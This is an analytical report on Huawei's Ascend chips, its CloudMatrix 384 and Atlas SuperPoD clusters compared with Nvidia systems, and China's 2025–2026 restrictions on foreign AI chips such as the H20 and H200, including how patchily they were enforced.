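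The layers need far more connections than the small solder bumps inside HBM can provide. Huawei and its partners will use hybrid bonding, which presses tiny copper pads on two pieces of silicon directly together. The Chinese memory company YMTC already uses this method. Epoch AI finds that most of the bonding machines fall outside US export controls. That makes LogicFolding one of the few ways Huawei can still make denser chips, though the controls cover some of the equipment for connecting three or more layers.

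The yield formula explains much of the wait until 2030. The method mainly bonds two whole wafers face to face, so the factory cannot pick out good dies before bonding, and a stack works only if both layers do. At the defect density used earlier, 49% of stacks the size of a Kirin phone processor would work, compared with about 12% at the size of the 950's die and between 1% and 2% at 800 mm². These figures do not include failures in the bonding itself.

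Heat is the other obstacle. A phone processor draws perhaps 10 watts, while an Ascend chip draws hundreds, and heat escapes less easily from a stack than from a single layer. Huawei is therefore starting with phones, which also sell in the tens of millions and so give the factories plenty of practice. Its 2026 Kirin chip has two layers, though only in the most critical parts, and three more generations of phone chips will follow before the first folded Ascend, the 990.

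Huawei reports that folding raised the Kirin's density by 54%, cut its power use by 41% and increased its top speed by 13%. The last two gains do not occur together. Huawei measured the power saving with the chip running slower and at a lower voltage than its predecessor, and the speed gain at full voltage. Density rose from 155 million transistors per square millimetre to 238 million, but Huawei's roadmap then has it growing only about 5% a year, to 292 million in 2030, before jumping to 400 million in 2031. Two complete layers could hold at most about 310 million, so the 2031 target probably requires a third layer or a denser design.

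Nvidia's Feynman generation, due in 2028, will reportedly stack logic made on TSMC's 1.6-nanometre-class process. Epoch AI estimates that this would give it more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 137 million for the unfolded Ascend 970 of the same year. If both companies keep to their schedules, Huawei will ship its first stacked AI chip two years after Nvidia does.

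## CloudMatrix 384 and the SuperPoDs: joining many weaker chips into one system

Huawei does not plan to stack its Ascend chips until 2030, so its main way of making up for weak chips before then is to connect more of them. In March 2025 it launched a system that joins 384 Ascend 910Cs closely enough for software to treat them as one computer. Huawei sells the hardware as the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD and rents it out through its cloud service as CloudMatrix 384, the name most analysts use for both.

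A large language model runs on many chips, which exchange intermediate results many times for every token. In an older Nvidia cluster, fast links join the eight chips inside a server, and anything sent to another server goes over a much slower network. CloudMatrix uses fast links to join 384 chips across 16 racks.

### How CloudMatrix 384 connects its chips

*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), by engineers at Huawei and the AI infrastructure company SiliconFlow, describes the network in detail. Twelve of the racks do the computing, and the other four hold only switches. Each compute rack has four servers, and each server contains eight Ascend chips, four general-purpose processors and seven switch chips. The switch chips in the servers form the network's first tier. The second tier, in the four switch racks, has seven groups of 16 switch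 chips. Each of a server's seven switch chips connects to all 16 chips in a different group.

A message to another server goes up through a first-tier switch, across a second-tier switch and down into the other server. The links leaving a server can carry as much as the links inside it, so all 384 chips can send at full speed at once, whichever servers they are sending to. Engineers call such a network non-blocking. Zuo and colleagues report that bandwidth between servers is less than 3% below bandwidth within a server, and that the longer route adds less than a microsecond of delay.

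The wiring also explains the number 384. Each second-tier switch has 48 ports and uses one for each server, so the network is full at 48 servers of eight chips. Up to that size, switches cost about the same per chip as the system grows, provided that no ports stay empty. A larger non-blocking network would need either switches with more ports or a third tier, and a third tier would add another full set of links to carry the same traffic.

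Xu explained in his 2025 speech that copper cables are reliable but can connect two cabinets at most. Longer links need optical fibre, with a transceiver at each end to convert electrical signals to light and back. According to *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), CloudMatrix has 6,912 transceivers, or 18 per chip, and no copper cables. Epoch AI, however, thinks that Huawei uses copper within each rack.

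### Why Nvidia stops at 72 chips

Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 fits 72 Blackwell chips into one rack, so copper cables can connect them all. Its network is also non-blocking, and each chip can send 900 gigabytes a second (GB/s), compared with 392 GB/s for a 910C. Outside the rack, the rate falls to 50 GB/s per chip, so Nvidia relies on software to keep the heaviest traffic inside the rack.

In 2022 Nvidia announced a system much like CloudMatrix, with 256 chips, optical links and two tiers of switches. According to Patel and colleagues, Nvidia never put it into production because the many optical transceivers made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Nvidia also has less need to link so many chips. A Blackwell chip does about three times as much arithmetic as a 910C, so a smaller group can handle the part of a job that requires constant communication between chips.

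Companies with stronger chips also build large domains. Google, which can have its chips made at TSMC, joins as many as 9,216 of them, using a cheaper layout in which communication speed depends on where the chips sit. Nvidia plans domains of 144 and 576 chips for its Rubin Ultra generation, reportedly delayed to 2028, and may reach 1,152 with the generation after that. The size of Huawei's systems is therefore poor evidence of escalation, and their cost per unit of computing is more informative.

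### The two systems compared

The figures below are SemiAnalysis estimates from 2025, reported in the Tom's Hardware article *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*.

| | GB200 NVL72 | CloudMatrix 384 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 72 | 384 | 5.3 |
| 16-bit arithmetic | 180 PFLOPS | 300 PFLOPS | 1.7 |
| Memory | 13.8 TB | 49.2 TB | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth | 576 TB/s | 1,229 TB/s | 2.1 |
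| Total scale-up bandwidth, one direction | 65 TB/s | 134 TB/s | 2.1 |
| System power | 145 kW | 559 kW | 3.9 |
| Power per PFLOPS | 0.81 kW | 1.86 kW | 2.3 |
| Power per TB/s of memory bandwidth | 0.25 kW | 0.46 kW | 1.8 |
| Power per TB of memory | 10.5 kW | 11.4 kW | 1.1 |

CloudMatrix does two-thirds more arithmetic than the Nvidia rack but draws almost four times as much power. It uses 1.86 kW per PFLOPS, compared with 0.81 kW for Nvidia's rack. A buyer with access to both could get CloudMatrix's 300 PFLOPS from one and two-thirds Nvidia racks, which would draw about 242 kW. Patel and colleagues give slightly worse ratios for Huawei, with 4.1 times the total power and 2.5 times the power per unit of arithmetic.

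The penalty is smaller for memory bandwidth, which matters most in decode. But CloudMatrix uses a lot of HBM, the part that is hardest for Huawei to replace. A full system contains 3,072 stacks of it and has about twice as much memory per unit of arithmetic as Nvidia's rack.

Patel and colleagues consider the system's power use a real drawback but not a limit in China, which since 2011 has added as much generating capacity as the entire US grid. On this view, Huawei is using China's abundant electricity to make up for what it lacks, as any manufacturer might, with or without a rival. But this is a poor trade because CloudMatrix also uses more silicon for the same amount of computing. Its 768 dies have roughly four times the total area of the Nvidia rack's 144 but provide 1.7 times the computing performance.

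### Serving DeepSeek-R1

The chips' combined ratings do not measure how well they work together. Zuo and colleagues tested this with R1, a 671-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Most of R1's layers contain 256 small networks called experts. The model sends each token to only eight of them, plus a shared expert that processes every token, so each token uses about 37 billion parameters.

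The test used 256 of the 384 chips. Huawei assigned 96 to prefill, in six groups of 16, and the other 160 to decode, as a single group. The memory attached to the general-purpose processors served as a shared store for the results of earlier prefill, so the system did not have to reprocess a whole conversation at every turn. Since every chip could reach this store quickly, the scheduler could send a request to any free chip. On a slower network, it would usually have to choose a server that already held the user's data. Reusing stored results for half of the input cut the wait for the first token by 34%.

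Decode depends more on the network. The 160 chips contain 320 dies, and each die held one expert. The model's ordinary experts took up 256 dies, copies of the shared expert took up 32, and the other 32 held extra copies to share the load of heavily used experts. In every mixture-of-experts layer, a die sends a token's data to the dies that hold the chosen experts, which compute the results and send them back. To speed this up, Huawei's engineers let the chips' arithmetic cores write directly into one another's memory, without a separate transfer engine. They also compressed each token's data to 8-bit numbers before sending it, which cut the message from 14 KB to 7.5 KB.

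The table compares the results with figures other developers published for Nvidia's H100 and the H800, a version of the H100 made for China. The last two rows show throughput divided by each chip's rated 8-bit performance.

| | Ascend 910C | H100 | H800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill, tokens/s per chip | 5,655 | 6,288 | 4,026 |
| Prefill with ideal or near-ideal load balance | 6,688 | 7,417 | 7,839 |
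| Decode, tokens/s per chip | 1,943 | 2,172 | 1,850 to 2,325 |
| Prefill, tokens/s per TFLOPS | 3.76 | 3.18 | 2.03 |
| Decode, tokens/s per TFLOPS | 1.29 | 1.10 | 0.93 to 1.17 |

Huawei's headline prefill figure of 6,688 tokens a second is a projection that assumes work is divided perfectly evenly among the experts. The measured figure was 15% lower.

The decode figure applies when each user can wait up to 50 milliseconds per token. Throughput is simply the number of requests that a chip serves at once, divided by the time each token takes. At 96 requests and 49.4 milliseconds, that gives 1,943 tokens a second. A faster response requires smaller batches:

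| Limit per token | Requests at once, per chip | Time achieved | Tokens/s per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 96 | 49.4 ms | 1,943 |
| 30 ms | 24 | 24.6 ms | 974 |
| 15 ms | 8 | 14.9 ms | 538 |

Serving each user about three times as fast thus costs 72% of the chip's output.

Relative to its rated performance, the 910C produced 17% more decode tokens than the H100. This is surprisingly good for a chip with immature software, but Huawei ran the tests itself, on a model its engineers had tuned the whole system for. The H100 figure also came from different conditions, with larger batches and a slightly longer time per token. Both figures assumed that 70% of the tokens the model guessed in advance would be correct.

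A bigger problem is that the Nvidia chips in the comparison ran in eight-chip servers. The results therefore show that CloudMatrix could compete with Nvidia's previous generation of systems, but Huawei built it to rival the NVL72. Epoch AI cites a later SemiAnalysis measurement of 9,228 tokens a second per chip on an NVL72 with newer GB300 chips, at about 35 tokens a second for each user. CloudMatrix produced 974 per chip at about 41 tokens a second for each user. The tests differ in date and software, and perhaps in the model, so the comparison is very rough. If it is even roughly right, one 72-chip rack would produce more tokens than all 384 Ascends.

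### From 384 chips to 8,192

In September 2025 Xu announced two much larger systems. (One EFLOPS is 1,000 PFLOPS.)

| | Atlas 950 SuperPoD | Atlas 960 SuperPoD |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 8,192 Ascend 950DTs | 15,488 Ascend 960s |
| Cabinets | 160, of which 32 for communication | 220, of which 44 for communication |
| Floor space | 1,000 m² | 2,200 m² |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 8 EFLOPS | 30 EFLOPS |
| Memory | 1,152 TB | 4,460 TB |
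| Total bandwidth of all chips' links | 16 PB/s | 34 PB/s |
| Planned date | Q4 2026 | Q4 2027 |

The Atlas 950 has three levels. A cabinet holds 64 chips, 16 cabinets form a pod of 1,024, and another layer of switches joins eight pods. Epoch AI concludes that Huawei cannot make a network of this size non-blocking.

A non-blocking network is difficult to build because every level has to be able to carry everything the chips below it can send. Each 950 can send about 1 TB/s, so the top level would need to accept 8,192 TB/s from the eight pods. It would use all of that capacity if every chip sent data to another pod at once. Even if destinations were random, 87.5% of the traffic would cross the top level, and less than 1% would stay inside a cabinet.

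If Huawei gave the top level a quarter of the full capacity, random traffic could run at only 29% of the chips' nominal speed (0.25 ÷ 0.875). Huawei has not disclosed the real fraction, but with any shortfall, neighbouring chips communicate quickly while distant ones share links that other traffic may already be filling. Software then has to place each part of a job so that the heaviest exchanges stay between neighbouring chips.

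According to Epoch AI, Huawei hasn't published either of the two measurements that would show how serious the problem is. The first is bisection bandwidth, which is how much data can cross between two halves of a system when every chip sends to the other half. The second is pairwise bandwidth, the rate between two particular chips, which in this design depends on where they are. Huawei's 16 PB/s is only the sum of what 8,192 chips can send and receive at their own ports, and would be the same however little capacity the top level had. Xu's claim that this is 62 times the bandwidth of Nvidia's coming rack therefore compares a total that may be unusable in practice with one that Nvidia's chips can use in full.

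Mixture-of-experts models suit such a network because they send many small messages. In Huawei's test with R1, exchanging a token's data with eight experts took about 172 KB per layer, or roughly 10 MB per token across the model's 58 mixture-of-experts layers. At 1,943 tokens a second, each chip sent about 19 GB/s on average, a twentieth of what its links could carry. The delay in starting and finishing each message therefore matters more than the link's bandwidth. Epoch AI cites a Huawei figure that 96% of the messages in this kind of work are two bytes long, a count that presumably includes control signals as well as token data.

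Spreading the experts out also helps a weak chip directly, because each chip holds fewer of them and reads less from memory. But as Zuo and colleagues increased the number of dies exchanging tokens from 8 to 256, the bandwidth each die achieved when sending fell from 71 to 54 GB/s, even on CloudMatrix's non-blocking network.

It is less clear that anyone needs 8,192 chips in one domain to serve a model. R1 used 160 chips for decode, so a single pod could hold six such groups. Huawei says models are approaching 10 trillion parameters, about 15 times as many as R1. At 8 bits each, those parameters would fit in the memory of 70 Ascend 950DTs, although the users' data would need many more chips. Training is the strongest case for the largest systems because it needs far more memory per parameter. It also moves data in much larger blocks, so the missing bandwidth figures matter most for training.

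### What had shipped by December 2026

The 384-chip system is in wide commercial use. In September 2025, Xu put the number deployed at more than 300. The total had passed 750 by July 2026, according to *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* (陶, 2026), and 1,000 by September 2026, according to *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲* (杨, 2026). 华尔街见闻 gave the last figure for the newer 950 systems, but 杨's account of the speech clearly assigns it to the 910C. If all 1,000 were full, they would contain 384,000 chips, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and draw about 560 megawatts.

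The Atlas 950 SuperPoD has so far appeared at an eighth of its planned size. Huawei first showed it to the public in July 2026, at a Shanghai conference previewed in Li's *Huawei to unveil largest Ascend SuperPoD at Xi-opened WAIC* (2026). The machine on display had 16 compute cabinets and 1,024 chips. A cloud service based on the same configuration opened in China on 30 September, on the schedule reported in TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). It opened overseas on 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026).

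The first cluster built from the 950DT, the version for decode and training, began operating only in mid-November. It cost about 1 billion yuan ($150 million) and serves foreign customers, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026).

None of these announcements describes an 8,192-chip system in service, although Huawei had scheduled one for the last quarter of 2026. 陶 writes that the design can still expand to that size, but Xinhua's *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施* (2026) gives 1,024 as the maximum for the 950 generation. A 1,024-chip system is a single pod, so it does not need the top layer of switches. Customers can therefore buy the easier part of the network, but the top layer, which raises the most doubt, remains unproven.

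In September 2026 Huawei also presented a smaller next-generation system, the Atlas 960E SuperPoD. It has up to 4,096 chips, about a quarter of the 15,488 in the company's 2025 roadmap, so the systems Huawei is bringing to market are growing more slowly than planned. Huawei intends to sell an air-cooled version from the third quarter of 2027 and a liquid-cooled one from the fourth. The 960E may be only one of several models, and its smaller size could reflect scarce chips, network limits or what customers want.

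### Whether the system makes up for the chip

Patel and colleagues make the most favourable case for Huawei. They say its chips are a generation behind Nvidia's but its scale-up systems are arguably a generation ahead, because using five times as many chips more than makes up for each one being a third as fast. The R1 test gives this view some support. Engineers often hide communication delays by working on a second batch of tokens while the first is in transit. SGLang's developers, whose software produced the H100 results, reported a 35% gain from this technique, while Huawei gained only 6% to 9% in decode. Zuo and colleagues attribute the difference to Huawei's faster network, which left less waiting time to hide.

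A large domain can also leave fewer chips idle, because jobs of different sizes fit into it more easily. Zuo and colleagues used records of real workloads to simulate how many chips a scheduler could assign. When jobs needed about ten closely connected chips on average, the scheduler could assign more than 94% of the chips in a 384-chip system, but less than 91% in a 224-chip system.

Huawei makes a much bolder claim for training. David Wang said in September 2026 that communication takes more than 40% of training time in conventional clusters. He also cited a Huawei simulation of 100,000 chips in which systems of about 4,000 chips achieved 2.75 times the utilisation of eight-chip servers. These figures are hard to reconcile. If communication took 40% of the time, removing it completely would make training only 1.67 times as fast. For a gain of 2.75 times, the larger systems would have to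 eliminate communication and other delays that took up about 64% of the time. Measurements from a real training run would be far more convincing.

One drawback of the optical links is the power they use. For the Atlas 960E, Huawei has developed a component that converts signals to light within a few centimetres of the chip. newswit's *Huawei Launches the World's First NPO-based SuperPoD* (2026), a reposted Huawei press release, states that 5,500 of these components replace 48,000 conventional optical modules and save more than 550 kW, or about 134 watts per chip. That saving is substantial, but CloudMatrix draws roughly 1,460 watts per chip in total, so better optics can remove only part of Huawei's power disadvantage.

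More chips also mean more failures. When Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on about 16,000 Nvidia chips, it had 419 interruptions in 54 days, according to 陶. At the same rate per chip, a 384-chip system would have one interruption every five days, a 1,024-chip system one every two days, and an 8,192-chip system one every six hours. Huawei says that its new service can recover within 10 minutes and sustain a training run for 40 days. At that speed, an 8,192-chip system's four interruptions a day would take up less than 3% of its time, plus the time needed to repeat any lost work. Xu also claimed that Huawei had made its optical links 100 times more reliable. Failures are manageable if these claims hold up, but the claims all come from Huawei.

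Assembly and software problems are harder to quantify. Nvidia had trouble manufacturing racks of 72 chips, and a full Atlas 950 would have more than 100 times as many. Programmers would also have to pay close attention to where each part of a model runs because the system's network is uneven, and they would be using software that is already less mature than Nvidia's.

Even a perfect network can only raise the share of the chips' rated performance that customers use. If Huawei's customers somehow used twice as large a share as Nvidia's customers, Nvidia's lead of about 26 to one in 2026 output would still be about 13 to one.

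Xu's own comparison shows the same limit in a single system. He said the full Atlas 950, which fills 160 cabinets, would have 6.7 times the computing power of the Nvidia rack due in late 2026, so seven of those racks would match it. At 4-bit precision, the figures in Tom's Hardware imply that five would be enough. The Nvidia racks would not share one fast network, but many jobs would not need one.

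System engineering therefore helps individual customers more than it helps China as a whole. A developer that cannot buy an NVL72 can run a very large model on CloudMatrix at a tolerable speed, though it uses more electricity. China's total computing capacity still depends on how many chips Huawei can make and how good they are.

The project's history is also evidence against reading it as escalation. Huawei began research on UnifiedBus, the protocol that connects its SuperPoDs, in 2019, three years before the United States imposed broad controls on AI chips. Xu attributed the SuperPoD strategy to China's lag in chip manufacturing, which he expected to last. A company that expects to have only inferior chips has good reason to learn to combine them, even if it does not care who wins.

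## The 2025 ban on foreign AI chips in state-funded data centres

In 2025, Chinese officials began turning away Nvidia chips that US rules allowed Chinese companies to buy. This is a possible sign of escalation, and better evidence of it than Huawei's chips and SuperPoDs, which are what one would expect from a country that cannot buy anything better.

### From a local quota to pressure over the H20

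The earliest of these measures was a Shanghai guideline that called for more than 50% of the computing and storage chips in the city's AI data centres to be domestic by 2025. PC Gamer quotes the guideline from the South China Morning Post. The newspaper also reported that the quota had since become compulsory nationwide, but its only source was an unnamed adviser in the data-centre industry.

Accounts of the national rule differ on who has to follow it. OODA Loop's *China mandates domestic firms source 50% of chips from Chinese producers* applies it to all domestic data centres in one sentence and to publicly owned ones in another. Either way, an operator that met the quota could still buy almost half its chips from Nvidia. (The later plan for a national computing network raises the domestic share to 80%.)

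Officials went further with the H20, a chip that Nvidia had slowed down to meet US export limits for China. The US government blocked even this chip earlier in 2025, then agreed to license it. In August, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said a "select number" of Chinese customers had received licences but Nvidia had not yet shipped any chips under them (Fortune, 2025). The delay may have been partly because Nvidia and the US government had not finalised an agreement for Nvidia to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China.

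Chinese officials summoned Nvidia's representatives over suspected security vulnerabilities in the H20 chip, then urged Chinese technology companies to stop ordering the products Nvidia made for China, according to Goreja's *China bans foreign AI chips in state-funded data centres amid US tensions*. In mid-September, Beijing banned certain Nvidia chips outright. A day later, Huawei announced plans for faster chips and larger clusters, according to Semafor's *China tech companies tout AI chip advancements* (2025). Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, said it had "fully adapted" its infrastructure to domestic hardware.

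### The guidance of November 2025

On 5 November 2025 Reuters reported a much broader order. According to its story, published in The Jakarta Post as *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say* (2025), regulators had told new data-centre projects with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips they had installed and cancel any planned purchases. Regulators would decide on more advanced projects case by case.

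The threshold limited the cost of the order, because a project at an early stage can change its racks, power supplies and cooling fairly cheaply, while a nearly finished one might need expensive rebuilding. Regulators would have had no reason to make this distinction if they had wanted to remove foreign chips regardless of cost.

Reuters's information about the order comes entirely from two unnamed people. They did not say which regulators had issued it, and they said it was unclear whether it applied nationwide or only in certain provinces. China's internet regulator and its economic planning agency did not respond to Reuters.

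Government tenders seen by Reuters indicated that AI data-centre projects had drawn more than $100 billion in state funding since 2021, and most data centres in China had received some state money for construction. A rule that applies to any project with state funding could therefore cover most of the industry, including private companies with a modest local grant. Reuters could not establish how many projects the order covered.

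Some projects stopped before construction began. One of the sources said a private technology company with state funding had put on hold a facility in a northwestern province where it had planned to install Nvidia chips. Reuters did not report how many projects were suspended.

### Why refusing a legal chip matters

The guidance covered Nvidia's H20, H200 and B200, the last of which belongs to the newer Blackwell generation. In November 2025 US rules still barred Nvidia from selling the H200 and B200 to China, although both were widely available there on the grey market. Beijing was therefore telling projects to give up two chips that they already could not buy legally. Only the H20 is evidence of whether China would refuse a chip that Washington allowed it to buy.

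The H20 is a weaker test than it first appears, because it was not clearly better than Huawei's Ascend 910C, and a Chinese company could reasonably prefer either chip. By Nvidia's specifications, the H20 runs at about 0.15 PFLOPS with 16-bit numbers, a fifth of the 910C's speed. But it reads its memory faster, at 4 TB/s compared with 3.2 TB/s, which suits it to decode, and it runs CUDA, so developers don't have to rewrite their software.

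The H200 is a much better test. It matches the H100's arithmetic performance and has faster memory. It provides about twice as much computing as an Ascend 950 and a quarter more than a 910C. Any H200 that Beijing blocked after Washington approved its sale was one that a Chinese company could otherwise have bought legally.

It might seem that a government would make such a sacrifice only if it cared a great deal about winning. The lottery contest implies the opposite. In that model, the laggard's expected net gain is

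V·c₁²/(c₁ + c₂)²

which falls whenever the laggard's own unit cost, c₂, rises. If refusing foreign chips raised that cost from three times the leader's to four times, the laggard's expected gain would drop from 0.0625V to 0.04V. A more valuable prize makes the loss larger. Eagerness to win therefore cannot, by itself, explain why a government would raise its own companies' costs.

Refusing foreign chips can make sense in a longer contest if it lowers costs later. Guaranteed orders let Huawei and SMIC gain experience, and developers who cannot get Nvidia chips have to write software for Huawei's CANN platform. Reuters says Chinese chips had struggled in the market partly because developers were reluctant to leave Nvidia's reliable software. But a government would also want these benefits if it were building up an industry or preparing to lose access to foreign chips, without trying to beat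 a rival.

Some direct evidence supports the insurance explanation. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), which relays reporting by The Register, attributes Beijing's push for domestic accelerators to its concern over the American block on the H20 earlier in 2025. The H20 was a deliberately weakened chip, so losing access to it gave China good reason to doubt future supplies of stronger ones. Huawei's Eric Xu made this argument in September 2026. He conceded that Chinese accelerators perform worse than imported ones but said that their supply is guaranteed. He also said that people in China do not accept a future in which outsiders decide which products they can have. Xu has a commercial interest in this argument, but recent events make it a reasonable one.

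In 2023 Beijing had already banned products made by Micron, the largest US memory company, from critical infrastructure. According to Reuters, that ban contributed to Micron's decision in 2025 to leave China's server chip market. Purchasing rules had therefore helped drive out a foreign supplier in a part of the chip industry where nobody was talking about a race to advanced AI.

### The H200: approved in Washington, rationed in Beijing

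President Trump approved H200 exports in December 2025. In January 2026 his administration began reviewing licences for eligible Chinese customers case by case, subject to conditions, according to AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026). By then Beijing had switched to promoting domestic chips, the Associated Press reported in *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026).

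Chinese companies needed approval from both Washington and Beijing to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, and for months Beijing blocked the purchases. Its position softened in July. Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, cites a source who said the government planned to let selected companies, including Alibaba, buy limited numbers of H200s. ByteDance and DeepSeek also learned that approvals were coming. Each company would have to explain why it could not use a domestic chip.

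Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026) shows that Kessler's description covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland.

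Slow American licensing could have had the same result, but other reporting makes it less likely to be the main cause. In The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three people said that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster.

The first sizeable deliveries became public in August. Citing the Financial Times, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. The United States had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000. Beijing wanted them to keep the rest outside the mainland to support domestic chipmakers, and regulators told companies that they could ship chips to Hong Kong, which has its own customs system. The FT's information came from two unnamed people, but it is consistent with Nvidia's second-quarter results, in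 which H200 shipments to the region brought in less than 1% of data-centre revenue.

If both companies used their full US allowance, Beijing was letting in 20,000 chips and keeping out 180,000. The excluded chips would have about a fifth as much computing power as Epoch AI expects from Huawei's entire 2026 output. Huawei could not fill its orders at the time, with the 910C sold out and 950PRs scarce, so a company denied an H200 often could not buy an Ascend instead.

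Chinese companies did not necessarily lose the use of these chips, however, because regulators objected to where the chips were located. ByteDance, for example, could still train a model on H200s in another country. The policy kept the mainland market for domestic suppliers while allowing companies to add computing power abroad, so China gave up less computing power than one would infer from the import figures.

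Hong Kong is a poor place for large clusters. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that the city cannot power the chips. At 700 watts each, 180,000 H200s would draw 126 megawatts, and their servers and cooling would need a good deal more.

By mid-November Beijing had still not approved imports on a large scale, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment*. EconoTimes also estimates that 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, which is hard to believe. If that were right, six companies would have taken their full US allowance, nearly all of it after July. The stock would be almost as large as the number of Nvidia accelerators of every kind that IDC counted in China in the first half of the year, and its computing power would equal two-thirds of Huawei's annual output.

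### Nvidia's share of the Chinese market

Nvidia says its share of China's AI chip market fell from 95% in 2022 to zero. The fall came before the ban, since Reuters gave Nvidia's current share as zero in the story that revealed the November guidance. Nvidia had already lost its official business because of American controls and China's earlier pressure over the H20. The guidance helped stop that business from coming back.

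IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia accelerators arriving in China in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier but still 34% of the market. Huawei shipped 572,000, or 28%, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). Alibaba's chip unit T-Head had 7%, Cambricon 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%. Nine of the eleven Chinese chipmakers that IDC tracks increased their shipments.

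These figures and IDC's 2025 totals (about 2.2 million for Nvidia and 812,000 for Huawei) together give a rough half-yearly series.

| Accelerators shipped in China | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.2 million | 1 million | 678,000 |
| Huawei | 300,000 to 400,000 | 400,000 to 500,000 | 572,000 |

By IDC's count, about a million Nvidia accelerators reached Chinese customers in the same half-year that Nvidia put its share at zero. The two companies must be measuring different things. Nvidia's statements concern what it can sell directly to Chinese data centres. IDC did not say which products it counted, or whether they included leading chips such as the B200 and B300. Some of the accelerators may be weaker products that US rules permit, and others may be chips that Nvidia sold elsewhere and intermediaries brought into China.

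The series fell faster after the ban, by 32% in the following half-year compared with roughly 17% between the two halves of 2025. But the ban was one of several pressures on Nvidia's sales. IDC attributes the lower share to US controls and the growth of Chinese competitors, and tighter American limits could have reduced shipments even if Beijing had done nothing.

At the end of September 2026, Huawei's Eric Xu said Ascend had overtaken Nvidia in Chinese sales. Huawei relied on its own data and acknowledged that figures for Nvidia's share in China are hard to collect. Nvidia still led by about 19% in IDC's figures for the first half of the year. Both Huawei and IDC could be right, since Nvidia's shipments had just fallen by about a third in six months while Huawei's were growing. If those trends continued, Huawei would have passed Nvidia during the second half of the year.

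Unit counts are also a poor measure of which chips are used for the most demanding work. Domestic chips together passed 50% of the market by July, but Nvidia still dominated the training of the most advanced models, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026).

### How far Beijing enforced the ban

Chinese project documents suggest that enforcement was patchy. In November 2026 Reuters published a review of more than 150 procurement notices, investment plans, construction contracts and company disclosures, which described projects and equipment agreements built around Nvidia's H100, H200 and H800 and worth more than 23 billion yuan (over $3 billion). According to AsiaOne's copy of the report, the buyers included universities, regional computing centres and ventures backed by local governments. These buyers are the most likely to have state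 funding, and so to fall under the guidance.

The total overstates how many chips evaded the ban, because it includes buildings, power systems and planned investments that may never go ahead. A site in Gansu, in the northwest, was due to install thousands of Nvidia chips before the end of the year, but Reuters could not tell whether they had arrived. A document that specifies Nvidia chips does not prove a violation either, since regulators could allow foreign chips in projects that were more than 30% complete.

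Even so, public institutions were still naming Nvidia chips in official paperwork, and some were running them. EconoTimes found a university procurement result from 21 October 2026 that listed two H200 cards. The buyers would probably have been more discreet if they had expected punishment.

Beijing let in 20,000 Nvidia H200s, which draw about 14 megawatts, but much larger quantities of Nvidia chips seem to have entered China in breach of US rules. Nanos, Patel and Sherman estimate in *No Red Flags* (2026) that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If all of these were in GB200 NVL72 racks drawing 145 kW each, they would fill about 10,000 racks and have roughly twice the computing power of Huawei's 2026 output. Older chips would provide less computing for the same power, and the estimate does not specify how many years of imports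 it covers.

Trade statistics provide part of the evidence. The value of servers that China records as imports from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan records as exports to China. China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records the first country it is shipped to, so a server made in Taiwan and sent through Malaysia appears only in China's figures. The gap shows that goods take indirect routes, but these goods include ordinary servers that anyone may export. Nanos and colleagues infer that many are AI systems because shipments from Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 per unit. They value the suspect trade in 2026 at about $11 billion or more.

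The same statistics are Chinese import records, so the servers in them passed through Chinese customs. If these were mostly AI systems, China was admitting restricted Nvidia hardware in bulk while it limited ByteDance and Tencent to 10,000 legal H200s each. Customs officers may not have known what the servers contained, or the government may have tolerated a trade that it did not want to approve openly. *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Bloomberg traced a GB300 rack at a Chinese data centre to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte.

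The results of the case-by-case reviews of half-built data centres under the guidance are unknown, but more is known about who gained formal exemptions from the H200 restrictions. ByteDance and Tencent received chips, while Alibaba and DeepSeek were on the list of expected approvals. Most of these companies train their own large models, the work for which domestic hardware is weakest. Liang reported in August that Chinese chips still could not fully replace the H200. Feng cites analysts who see the exemptions as a way to "temporarily ease the frontier training bottleneck" while domestic chipmakers catch up.

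Beijing thus allowed Nvidia's chips where refusing them would have hurt its leading AI developers most, and blocked them where buyers could get by with domestic chips or install Nvidia's abroad. It seems to have been protecting a young industry while trying to limit the damage to its AI companies. It let in only some H200s, whereas letting in all of them would have maximised computing power immediately and letting in none would have put independence above everything else.

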